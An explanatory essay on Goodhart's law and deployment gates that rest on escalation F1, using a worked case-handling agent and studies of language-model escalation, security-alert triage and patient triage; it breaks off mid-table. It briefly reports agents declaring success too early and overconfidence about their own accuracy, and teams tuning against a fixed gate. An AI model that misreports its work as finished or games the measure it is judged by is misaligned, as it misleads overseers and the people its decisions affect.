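# When one metric decides whether an AI system is deployed: Goodhart's law and the failures a score leaves out

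## What does it mean for one metric to decide whether an AI system is deployed?

A deployment gate is a rule that lets an organisation release an AI system only if the system meets stated conditions. The simplest gate requires only that a score on a set of test cases reach a threshold. The headline metric is the score that carries the most weight in the decision. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less trustworthy once people make it a target. A score that decides whether a system is released is a target for everyone who wants it released. A headline metric can also mislead when nobody is aiming at it, because it leaves out something that matters.

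### An agent that can hand cases to a person

Suppose an organisation wants an AI agent to process cases such as insurance claims or applications for a public benefit. The agent either handles each case alone or escalates it to a person. Before release, the organisation tests the agent on 10,000 cases, of which 500 need a person. The share of cases that need a person, here 5%, is called the prevalence. The organisation will deploy the agent if and only if its escalation F1, a score between 0 and 1, is at least 0.80.

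System A, the first candidate, produces these results:

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Handled alone | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

System A escalated 400 of the 500 cases that needed a person. These are the true positives (TP). It handled the other 100 alone, and these are missed escalations, or false negatives (FN). It also escalated 100 cases that it could have handled itself, which are needless escalations, or false positives (FP). It correctly handled the remaining 9,400 cases alone.

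Precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a person. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated.

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 400 / 500 = 0.80

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 400 / 500 = 0.80

Escalation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which means that its reciprocal is the average of their reciprocals:

1 / F1 = ½ × [(TP + FP) / TP + (TP + FN) / TP] = (2TP + FP + FN) / 2TP

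Turned the right way up, that is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 800 / (800 + 100 + 100) = 0.80

So system A passes.

F1 is a reasonable choice here. Accuracy, the obvious alternative, is the share of all decisions that are right. An agent that never escalates anything would miss all 500 cases that need a person and still have an accuracy of 95%, close to system A's 98%. Its F1 would be 0. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of the two is 0.525, which makes the agent look moderately good, while F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.095.

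F1 is at least 0.80 exactly when missed and needless escalations together number no more than half the correct escalations. System A has 200 mistakes and 400 correct escalations, so it only just passes. With one more needless escalation, its score would be 800 / 1,001, just under the threshold, and the organisation would not release it. Under this rule, a missed escalation counts the same as a needless one, and the 9,400 cases in the largest cell do not count at all.

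Escalation F1 is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the organisation's goal. That goal might be that nobody loses a benefit because software dealt with a case it should have passed on, and that staff have time for the cases that do reach them. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky give as their first principle that any metric is "just a proxy for what you really care about". Even the column headings in the table are proxies. "Needed a person" means, in practice, that somebody looked at the case and gave it that label.

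### Describing a system, releasing it, training it

A metric can be used in different ways, and the mildest is only to describe a system. Banks run software that flags transactions as possible money laundering, and investigators then sort the alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tests, on synthetic data, a system that uses a language model to recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert. The paper reports an escalation F1 of 0.62. It also reports a measure of precision and recall across all possible cut-offs (0.75) and several measures of whether the system's explanations rest on real evidence, such as the validity of its citations (0.98). The 0.62 informs readers but doesn't automatically trigger any decision. It would fall short of the gate in the running example, but the comparison means little because the cases and labels are different.

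When one metric decides deployment, a system is released if its score reaches a set threshold and held back otherwise. If the threshold is 0.80, a system scoring 0.799 is held back, while systems scoring 0.80 and 0.95 are both released. A difference in score, however large or small, affects the decision only if it crosses the threshold.

The third use is training, where developers adjust the system itself to improve some measure. Thomas and Uminsky start from the standard definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance on a task, according to some performance measure, improves with experience. Training a neural network means finding parameters that reduce a cost function, which typically includes such a measure. They conclude that "by definition, deep learning is a process in which a measure is the target". Training therefore meets the precondition of Goodhart's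 law, but a definition cannot establish how much harm follows. The argument also doesn't cover gates, because an organisation can put a system through a gate without having trained it on the gate's score.

Gates and training differ in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training, tuning or selection pushes the score upwards. An organisation that builds one agent, tests it once and accepts the result puts hardly any pressure on escalation F1. But if the agent scores 0.77 and the team rewrites the agent's instructions and tests again, or builds twenty variants and keeps the best, it is optimising for the gate, even though the gate's wording hasn't changed.

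### Which decisions are consequential

How much a gate's error matters depends on the decisions the released system makes. If system A answers questions about parcel deliveries, 100 missed escalations will annoy some customers, but if it decides benefit claims, they may leave some people unable to pay their rent.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a consequential decision as a decision or action about a consumer that relates to providing something in a "covered domain", or to the consumer's access to it or their eligibility, selection or compensation for it. The covered domains are education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Decisions about price and other terms also count if they are reasonably likely to materially limit someone's access.

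The definition excludes administrative routing and customer service triage, as long as they do not materially influence whether a person gets the service. It also excludes all anti-money-laundering controls, so it would not cover the alert system that Torres and colleagues describe, even though that system's errors could be serious. It does cover an agent that handles insurance claims or benefit applications. Escalation is more than routing here because the agent decides every case it keeps, and a person should have decided the 100 cases that it failed to escalate.

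Colorado's definition applies to decisions about individual consumers, whereas releasing system A is a single decision that leads to 9,500 unsupervised decisions for every 10,000 cases. The act sets no minimum score. Its duties concern notice, the correction of personal data and, after an adverse outcome, "meaningful human review" on request, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the available evidence and must not default to the system's output. This is also a useful standard for what "a person" should mean in the running example, although escalation brings in a person before the decision, while the statutory review happens afterwards and only if the consumer asks.

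The act replaced a 2024 Colorado law that will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Law adopted the implementing rules, which treat debt collection as a financial service, on November 19, 2026 (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Enforcement may start later than January because the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (Moore & Van Allen, 2026) reports a court order that bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, if xAI files one.

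### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for an intermediate target they might be able to manage. They settled on monetary aggregates, such as the total of cash and certain bank deposits. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country naturally chose the aggregate that had until then shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

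The breakdown alone would not have been very surprising, since an oil shock, a jump in inflation, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates could each have upset a statistical relationship. But Goodhart was struck that it seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he stated as a law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography (1990) dates the conference to July 1975 and the printed volumes, which include two papers by Goodhart, to 1976.

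Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and he contrasts it in this respect with the Lucas critique. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy alters the behaviour of the people under it, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this argument and is a little more general, because the authorities have incentives too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation by others. Much the same applies to a deployment gate, since the organisation that sets the threshold is often the one that hopes to launch the product. Goodhart (2006) later asked whether the law could help to explain the euro area's experience of inflation.

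The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea while evaluating social programmes, possibly earlier, since versions of it date from 1969. He wrote in 1976, in the best-known version, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. He called these pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene", and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, and some officers failed to record complaints. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

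The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, where she was drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was examinations. The more everyone is expected to do well in them, the less the results distinguish one candidate from another.

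These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, and he hedges it with "tend to". In the running example, it would mean that agents with a high escalation F1 used to serve people well, and that this link weakens after F1 becomes the gate. Campbell's claim is a matter of degree, and it also covers damage to the work itself. Staff who want the agent to pass might start labelling difficult cases as ones that never needed a person. The score would go up, and the people with difficult cases would be worse off than before anyone measured anything. Strathern's version is unqualified and, taken literally, too strong, because a measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be worth having. Her examination example is more exact. If every agent that reaches the gate scores between 0.80 and 0.82, the score can no longer be used to tell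 good agents from bad ones, even if nobody has cheated.

### Two problems with one symptom

A good score can go with a bad result because the metric left something out from the start, or because it became a less reliable measure when people aimed at it. People often cite Goodhart's law in both cases without distinguishing them.

Thomas and Uminsky describe a measure that failed by omission. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the items in a patient's medical record that best predicted a future stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and having had a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a risk factor for stroke. The data recorded a stroke only when someone had access to medical care, went to a doctor, got the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.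 Nobody was gaming the measure, and it would have been just as wrong if no one had set a target for it.

Campbell's example from Texarkana is the opposite kind. Schools there hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, so on his view the test was informative until the payments spoiled it.

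With system A, an omission could be that the table has no entry for how long a person waits after the agent escalates the case. Even if the wait were three weeks, F1 would still be 0.80, and this would be true from the first day. Deterioration would occur if the team revised the agent against the same 10,000 cases month after month, and the score climbed to 0.88 without the agent improving on new cases.

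The two failures also need different remedies. Fresh test cases would expose the second but not the first, because nobody would be recording waiting times in those cases either. To tell the failures apart, an organisation needs a record from before the score decided deployment. If agents that scored 0.80 served people well then but agents with the same score do not now, the metric has probably deteriorated. If they served people equally badly in both periods, the metric left something out from the start. This comparison needs care because the cases may have changed too, just as oil prices and interest rates had changed by the time Goodhart spoke in Sydney.

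## What can two systems with the same escalation F1 do differently?

System A passes the gate with exactly 0.80, but a system that misses far more of the people who need help could get the same score. Suppose the organisation tests two more candidates, B and C, on the same 10,000 cases.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct escalations | 400 | 450 | 350 |
| Missed escalations | 100 | 50 | 150 |
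| Needless escalations | 100 | 175 | 25 |
| Cases for staff to review | 500 | 625 | 375 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Escalation F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

B's score is 900 / 1,125 and C's is 700 / 875. Both equal 0.8, so all three systems pass by the same margin. C misses three times as many cases as B but leaves staff 40% less to review.

How much this matters depends on what the mistakes cost. If a review costs 1 unit, whether or not the case needed it, and a missed case costs 20, then A costs 500 + 100 × 20 = 2,500, B costs 1,625 and C costs 3,375, more than twice as much as B. The figure of 20 is invented, and B is not always the cheapest. If a missed case costs 2.5 units, all three systems cost 750, and if it costs less than that, C is the cheapest.

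The 2.5 is built into the gate. Let E be the number of cases the agent escalates and N the number that need a person. Since TP + FP = E and TP + FN = N, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2TP / (E + N)

With N = 500 and F1 = 0.80, this gives E = 2.5 × TP − 500. An agent that catches one more case can therefore send staff 2.5 more cases (the one it caught and, on average, 1.5 needless ones) and keep the same score. In general, each extra case caught allows 2 / F1 more escalations. F1 counts a missed and a needless escalation equally, but catching a missed case makes room for more than one needless escalation because it removes an error and also adds a correct escalation, which at this threshold allows another half an error. The organisation set this ratio by choosing 0.80, although nobody there decided that a missed benefit claim is worth two and a half reviews.

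### Where the agent draws the line

B and C could even be the same model. Many classifiers estimate the probability that a case needs a person and escalate the case if that probability is above a cut-off. A lower cut-off gives more escalations and fewer misses.

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Calibrated means that among the cases given a probability of 30%, about 30% need a person. Escalating one more case, with probability s of needing a person, adds 1 to the denominator E + N and on average 2s to the numerator, so it raises the score only if 2s is larger than the score already reached. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this result, along with a more general version for scores that are not probabilities.

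If the best F1 a model can reach is 0.80, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half that, 0.40. The cut-off that minimises expected cost is much lower. Handling a case alone has an expected cost of 20 × s, where s is the probability that the case needs a person, and escalating it costs 1, so the agent should escalate whenever s is above 0.05. For a claim with a 30% chance of needing a person, handling it alone has an expected cost of 6, against 1 for a review, but an agent with the F1-maximising cut-off will keep it. The same is true of every case with a chance between 5% and 40%.

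Lipton and colleagues also point out that a cost-based cut-off depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error, while the F1-maximising cut-off depends on all the other cases in the batch. In their example, an item with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the cut-off is about 1/3 and the same item should not be flagged. Whether a person reviews a benefit claim would therefore depend partly on other people's claims. It also follows that a team that improves its model and retunes for F1 will raise the cut-off, so some borderline cases that used to reach a person no longer will.

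If a model has learned nothing and gives every case the same probability, it maximises F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues consider this undesirable in their own application, attaching 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, because a tagger with no useful information about a rare label would attach it to every article. Flagging everything is less clearly bad for escalation, since sending cases to a person is sensible when the agent can't tell which ones need it. At the prices above and a prevalence of 5%, such an agent costs 10,000 whether it escalates everything or nothing.

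### How language models choose between acting and escalating

All of this assumes that somebody sets a cut-off, but an agent built on a large language model may not have one that anyone chose. It reads the case and either acts or asks for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tried to measure the point at which such models switch from acting to asking for help.

They start from a cost calculation like the one above. An agent predicts what a person would decide and has some probability p of being right. Escalating costs a review. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × error cost. The agent should therefore act only when p is at least

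1 − (review cost / error cost)

With an error cost of 20 reviews, this threshold is 0.95, which is equivalent to the cut-off of 0.05 if handling a case that needed a person counts as the error. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 lets it act when that chance is only 0.85.

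The experiment covered eight models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families, on tasks with records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check, on which the models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. Each case came with a sentence about how reliable a simple rule was for similar cases, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model first made its prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement or escalate it.

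Because the stated reliability varied, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line and defined each model's "implicit threshold" as the level at which the model escalates half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
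| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

GPT-5-mini tended to act on predictions only slightly better than a coin toss. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half throughout, so the model would escalate most cases even if the rule were perfectly reliable. The exact values are approximate, because several of the curves did not fall steadily and a straight line describes them only roughly, but the imperfect fit is unlikely to explain such a wide spread. Model size doesn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

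The models also often misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate each model's confidence, the researchers removed the sentence about reliability, measured how often the model escalated, and used the earlier curve to find the reliability that would have produced that rate. Of 304 combinations of model and type of case, 201 showed overconfidence. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini seemed almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by 27 on some toxicity cases. The average hid these opposite errors, much as F1 can. Confidence also doesn't predict how often a model escalates, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and still escalated most of the time.

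To test whether this can be corrected, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They then counted how often each model's choice matched the best policy under that ratio, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
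| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone did much for the Qwen model. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. Even with both changes, Qwen chose wrongly about one time in five, and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the reliability from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model matched the lowest-cost policy 100% of the time in eleven of twelve combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth. These combinations included the film task, which was not in the training data.

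The model had learned to do the arithmetic but not to judge its own reliability, and few real insurance claims come with a statement of how often the agent will be right about them. Without the sentence about reliability, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and its success rate on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, the success rate fell to between 48% and 68%.

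The study suggests that a team that swaps one language model for another may unintentionally change how readily its agent escalates. The arithmetic of B and C shows that a gate based on F1 can miss such a change, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not compute F1, so they don't show how often that would happen.

### Which cases the agent misses

So far we have treated every missed escalation as equally serious. Suppose instead that 20 of the 500 cases that need a person are critical, say because the claimant would lose her home if the decision were wrong. System A misses 100 cases, B misses 50 and C misses 150, so each of them could miss all 20 critical cases and still pass. Even a system whose only mistakes were missing those 20 cases would pass, with an F1 of 960 / 980, or about 0.98.

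If misses fell at random, A would miss about 4 of the 20, B about 2 and C about 6. But they may not fall at random, since rare cases may also be of a kind the agent has seldom encountered.

Security teams' monitoring software produces far more alerts every day than they can investigate. Most are harmless, and somebody has to decide which to close and which to pass on. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave this job to language-model agents that could search the surrounding logs. They compared five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all with the same underlying model, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack.

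The best of the five reached an F1 of 0.744. Its recall was 0.596, so it closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts without escalating them. The published figures imply that it made only one needless escalation. This is a more extreme version of system C, with very high precision and low recall. A system with precision and recall both at 0.744 would have the same F1 but would miss about 58 attack alerts.

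Tsegai and colleagues traced many of the misses to searches that came back empty, which the agents tended to treat as a reason to close the alert. They then built their own system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It performed much better than the earlier agents, with an F1 of 0.958, and missed only 7 attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

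The 7 attack alerts that AIDA missed include most of the rarer attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of activity in which an attacker scans a website for weak points, and AIDA caught 217 of them. It missed 4 of the other 5. Those 5 were three scans for running services and two attempts to gain administrator rights on a machine, which is arguably a more serious stage of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues say the numbers are too small for any conclusion about how well AIDA handles such attacks, but they do show that these cases have little effect on the score.

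The same study includes a comparison similar to that of B and C. The researchers ran AIDA with several openly available models on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. It scored 0.777 with Gemma4 31B and 0.717 with GPT-OSS 120B. Both would fail a gate at 0.80, and the scores alone might make them look fairly similar. With Gemma, the system missed no attack alerts and made about 31 needless escalations. With GPT-OSS, it missed 21 of the 54 and made about 5 needless escalations. If each escalation counts as one review and each missed attack as 20, the total is 85 for Gemma and 458 for GPT-OSS. F1 ranks the two correctly, but the gate would reject a system that caught every attack and pass system C, which misses 30%.

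In medicine, the system with the best F1 may not be the one that makes the fewest dangerous errors. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had models sort 300 patient messages into four levels: self-care, a routine visit, urgent clinician review, and emergency. Their main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels. They plotted it against the under-triage rate, the share of messages that a model placed at too low a level.

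Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.475, compared with 0.404 for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate of all the configurations, 5.3%. Of the 63 messages that needed urgent or emergency attention, GPT-4o-mini put 62 in one of those two levels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 put 55. Zhou and Li conclude that the model with the lower macro-F1 may be preferable where missed escalations matter most.

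This evidence has weaknesses. The confidence intervals for the two macro-F1 scores overlap, and the reference labels came from two researchers who revised a language model's first attempt, with no clinician to adjudicate. Haiku also recognised slightly more of the 26 emergencies (65% against 62%). Macro-F1 was still useful, because the better language models generally beat the older kinds of classifier on both axes of the plot. The paper opposes letting any of these systems work unsupervised.

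### The cases that don't count, and how many there are

There is a historical reason why F1 ignores the 9,400 cases that system A correctly handled alone. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the measure to a 1979 book on information retrieval by C. J. van Rijsbergen, where the task was to judge a search engine. A search engine that returns ten documents has also correctly left out millions, and nobody wants to give it credit for that. What counts is how many of the relevant documents it found and how many of the returned ones were relevant. (Even the name seems to be an accident. It dates from a conference in 1992, where someone took a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for this one.)

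Because F1 leaves out the cases that a system correctly doesn't escalate, it has the advantage that nobody can raise it by padding the test with easy cases that don't need a person. Suppose a team adds 90,000 such cases and system A handles all of them correctly. Its accuracy rises from 98% to 99.8%, but its F1 stays at 0.80.

The disadvantage is that the score depends on which group of cases the organisation chooses to detect. If it chose the cases that "can be handled alone", system A would score 18,800 / 19,000, or 0.99, for the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues call this asymmetry problematic when both kinds of error have serious consequences, and mention that researchers have used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant.

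Christen and colleagues find the rationale for the F-measure weak and see little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean. They note that many papers give no reason for using the measure except that others in the field do. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, the computer scientist David Powers (2015) says more bluntly that the measure rests on a mistake and is "unsuitable for use in most contexts". Christen and colleagues are more careful, and they seem right that F1 suits problems where only one class is of interest and is inappropriate where both are. An escalation agent lies somewhere in between, because the cases that need a person matter most, but the agent's purpose is to handle the others.

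Van Rijsbergen did not in fact insist on equal weights. His measure has a parameter β that states how much more important recall is than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1 is the Fβ score with β = 1. With β = 2, the three systems no longer tie, and B scores 0.86, A 0.80 and C 0.74. Many people who use F1 may never have considered another value of β.

F1 ignores the correctly handled cases, but it still depends on how many cases don't need a person, because the system will needlessly escalate some of them. System A catches 80% of the cases that need a person and needlessly escalates 100 of every 9,500 that don't, about 1.05%. If those rates stay fixed and only the share of cases that need a person changes, its F1 changes too.

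| Share of cases that need a person | Precision | Recall | Escalation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The agent is the same in every row. It passes comfortably when half the test cases need a person and fails badly when only 1% do. Test sets often contain a larger share of the rare cases than real life does, because otherwise there would be too few to measure anything. Zhou and Li, for instance, used keywords to find messages that were more likely to be urgent. If a team enriches its test set this way and applies the gate to the resulting F1, part of the score comes from the sampling.

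At high prevalence the gate stops working altogether. An agent that escalates everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that forwards every case without reading it has an escalation F1 of only about 0.095 when 5% of the test cases need a person, and 0.67 when half do. When two thirds do, its F1 reaches 0.80 and it passes the gate.

In practice, the error rates rarely stay fixed when the cases change, which makes scores from different test sets even harder to compare. Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second simulated attack, where 5.9% of alerts were attack-related instead of 18%. Its F1 fell from 0.958 to 0.927. Calculations from the published figures show that it needlessly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts in the first test and 0.6% in the second. Its precision still fell, because the second test had many more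 harmless alerts for each attack alert. The second test had only 20 attack alerts and 2 needless escalations, so the difference could well be chance, but the two F1 scores alone don't show how small those counts are.

### What F1 is good for

This doesn't make accuracy or recall a better headline metric. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) tested software that routes IT engineers' requests to one of four specialised agents. Of the 351 requests, 289 belonged to the same agent. A router that ignored its input and always chose that agent would have an accuracy of 0.82 but a macro-F1 of 0.23.

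One of their real routers, which worked by keywords, had an accuracy above 0.9 but almost never recognised requests for a database query. Engineers tended to phrase these requests as "show me", which the keyword rules treated as a request for a chart. Macro-F1 and the recall for each agent revealed this failure. A router based on a language model scored 0.943 on accuracy and 0.827 on macro-F1. However, macro-F1 gives the four agents equal weight, even though one of them had only three requests in the whole test.

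F1 also penalizes a system that catches cases by flagging a great many. In the money-laundering test by Torres and colleagues, the method with the highest recall was a set of rules and thresholds that escalated 78% of the suspicious alerts. The system with the best escalation F1, 0.62, escalated 75%. But only 18% of the alerts the rules escalated were suspicious, against 53% for the other system, so the rules' F1 was 0.29. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would catch 3 more and give investigators about 290 more alerts to read. A bank would have to consider missing one suspicious alert as bad as reviewing nearly 100 extra alerts before the rules became the better choice.

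## Which failures never enter the score?

The failures so far have all been wrong choices between escalating a case and handling it alone, but a case can also go wrong when the agent makes the right choice. When a man applies for housing benefit after losing some of his working hours, somebody has to judge whether his case needs a person, and the agent has to work on it. If the agent escalates the case, a member of staff has to read what it passes on and decide. Escalation F1 records only whether the choice to escalate or not matched a label.

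### Who says that a case needed a person?

If the man's application is one of the 10,000 test cases, somebody has to label it. Suppose the labellers overlooked 100 cases that needed a person, so 1% of the labels are wrong. The effect on the score depends on what system A did with those 100 cases.

System A may have handled all 100 mislabelled cases without escalating them. They would then count among its 9,400 successes, although it actually missed 200 cases in total. With correct labels, its F1 would be 800 / 1,100, or 0.73. But the 100 could also be the cases that A seemed to escalate needlessly. A would then have been right to escalate them, and its F1 should be 1,000 / 1,100, or 0.91. The organisation would see an F1 of 0.80 in either case.

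The lower figure is more plausible if the agent and the labels share an origin. For example, a language model wrote the first draft of Zhou and Li's triage labels, and an agent built on a similar model could easily miss the same things.

Careful labellers can disagree without either being wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deciding when a language model that moderates online content should pass an item to a person. The method helps distinguish ambiguous content from a policy that doesn't say enough. If the benefit rules don't cover a man whose working hours change every week, rereading his application won't settle whether he qualifies. Experts also disagree about less open questions. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had experts identify the original cause of failures in agents' work, and pairs of experts agreed 81% of the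 time.

### The right choice, followed by the wrong action

Suppose the man's case is simple and the agent rightly keeps it, but looks up his income for the wrong year and pays him too little. This mistake doesn't lower escalation F1, because the agent was right not to escalate. If system A made such a mistake in 2% of the 9,400 cases it rightly kept, 188 people would get a wrong decision. That is nearly twice the number of missed escalations, and the F1 would still be 0.80.

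Guo and colleagues studied failures of this kind in three agents that one organisation used for customer service, data analysis and document processing. After the first month of their pilot, 34% of the customer-service agent's failures were of a type that the initial metrics had not captured. In these failures, which they call "parameter hallucination", the agent calls a tool with a value that has the right form but is wrong, as the benefits agent did with the year. They advise teams to "start with failure modes, not metrics". The 34% comes from one agent in one organisation, so another team shouldn't expect the same share, but few published figures show how much a real team's first metrics left out.

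Before the pilot, Guo and colleagues sorted the failures in 523 records of agents at work into 21 types. Only one type, choosing an interpretation without asking for clarification, is clearly a failure to seek help. The others include using the wrong tool, skipping a step and declaring success too early. An agent can make any of these mistakes in a case it was right to handle without help.

Checking the final answer would catch some of these failures, but perhaps fewer than one might hope. In 150 runs, human experts marked 195 steps as failing. A language model that judged only the final output flagged 41% of them. When the same model judged every step, with a record of which steps depended on which, it flagged 89%. This comparison somewhat understates how well the final check works, because it counts a bad step as missed even if the step did no harm to the result. For a benefit claim, though,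 a right answer reached by a wrong step may only be luck.

Some failures also begin before the agent makes any choice. Guo and colleagues traced 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to a software fault that cut off the text of the company's policies. An agent given only part of a policy may have no indication that it needs help.

### Asking too late, or badly

The agent may discover only halfway through that the man's case needs a person. By then it may have stopped his old payments or sent him a letter. If it then escalates the case, the table records a correct escalation but not the harm that came before it.

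In some kinds of work, it seems normal to discover late that information is missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) hid information that agents needed for software and database tasks, and let them ask for it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and asked about 11% when it could only read the task description. An agent that decides whether to escalate as soon as it has read a case would presumably miss many such gaps.

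Yet *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), reports tests of commercial coding agents in which some of the surrounding software strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to carrying out the work. In contrast, OpenAI says that its model GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex, the company's coding tool, and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody replies, the model goes ahead on its own assumptions in some cases and waits in others. This could save a good deal of time, but it also means that a log can show that the model asked about a decision even if no person ever made it.

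The hand-over can also be poor, but an escalation counts the same whether the agent passes on the man's payslips and a clear question or only the words "please review". Guo and colleagues found that information lost between an agent's own steps accounted for 11% of the failures they sorted and led to more subsequent errors than any other category. Information can also be lost in a hand-over to a person, who may not know that anything is missing.

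### A reviewer who doesn't really look

Two well-known problems make it doubtful that the 400 people whose cases system A correctly escalated got proper attention, though a reader of its table will probably assume they did. The first is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many warnings, most of them needless, tend to stop paying attention to them. The usual example is hospital staff whose software warns them about nearly every prescription. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. A tired reviewer who gets the man's file with the agent's draft decision attached may simply approve the draft.

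The effect could be large enough to reverse the order of systems A, B and C. Suppose staff have time to review 400 escalated cases carefully and approve any others without reading them, and that the cases they review are a random sample.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 500 | 625 | 375 |
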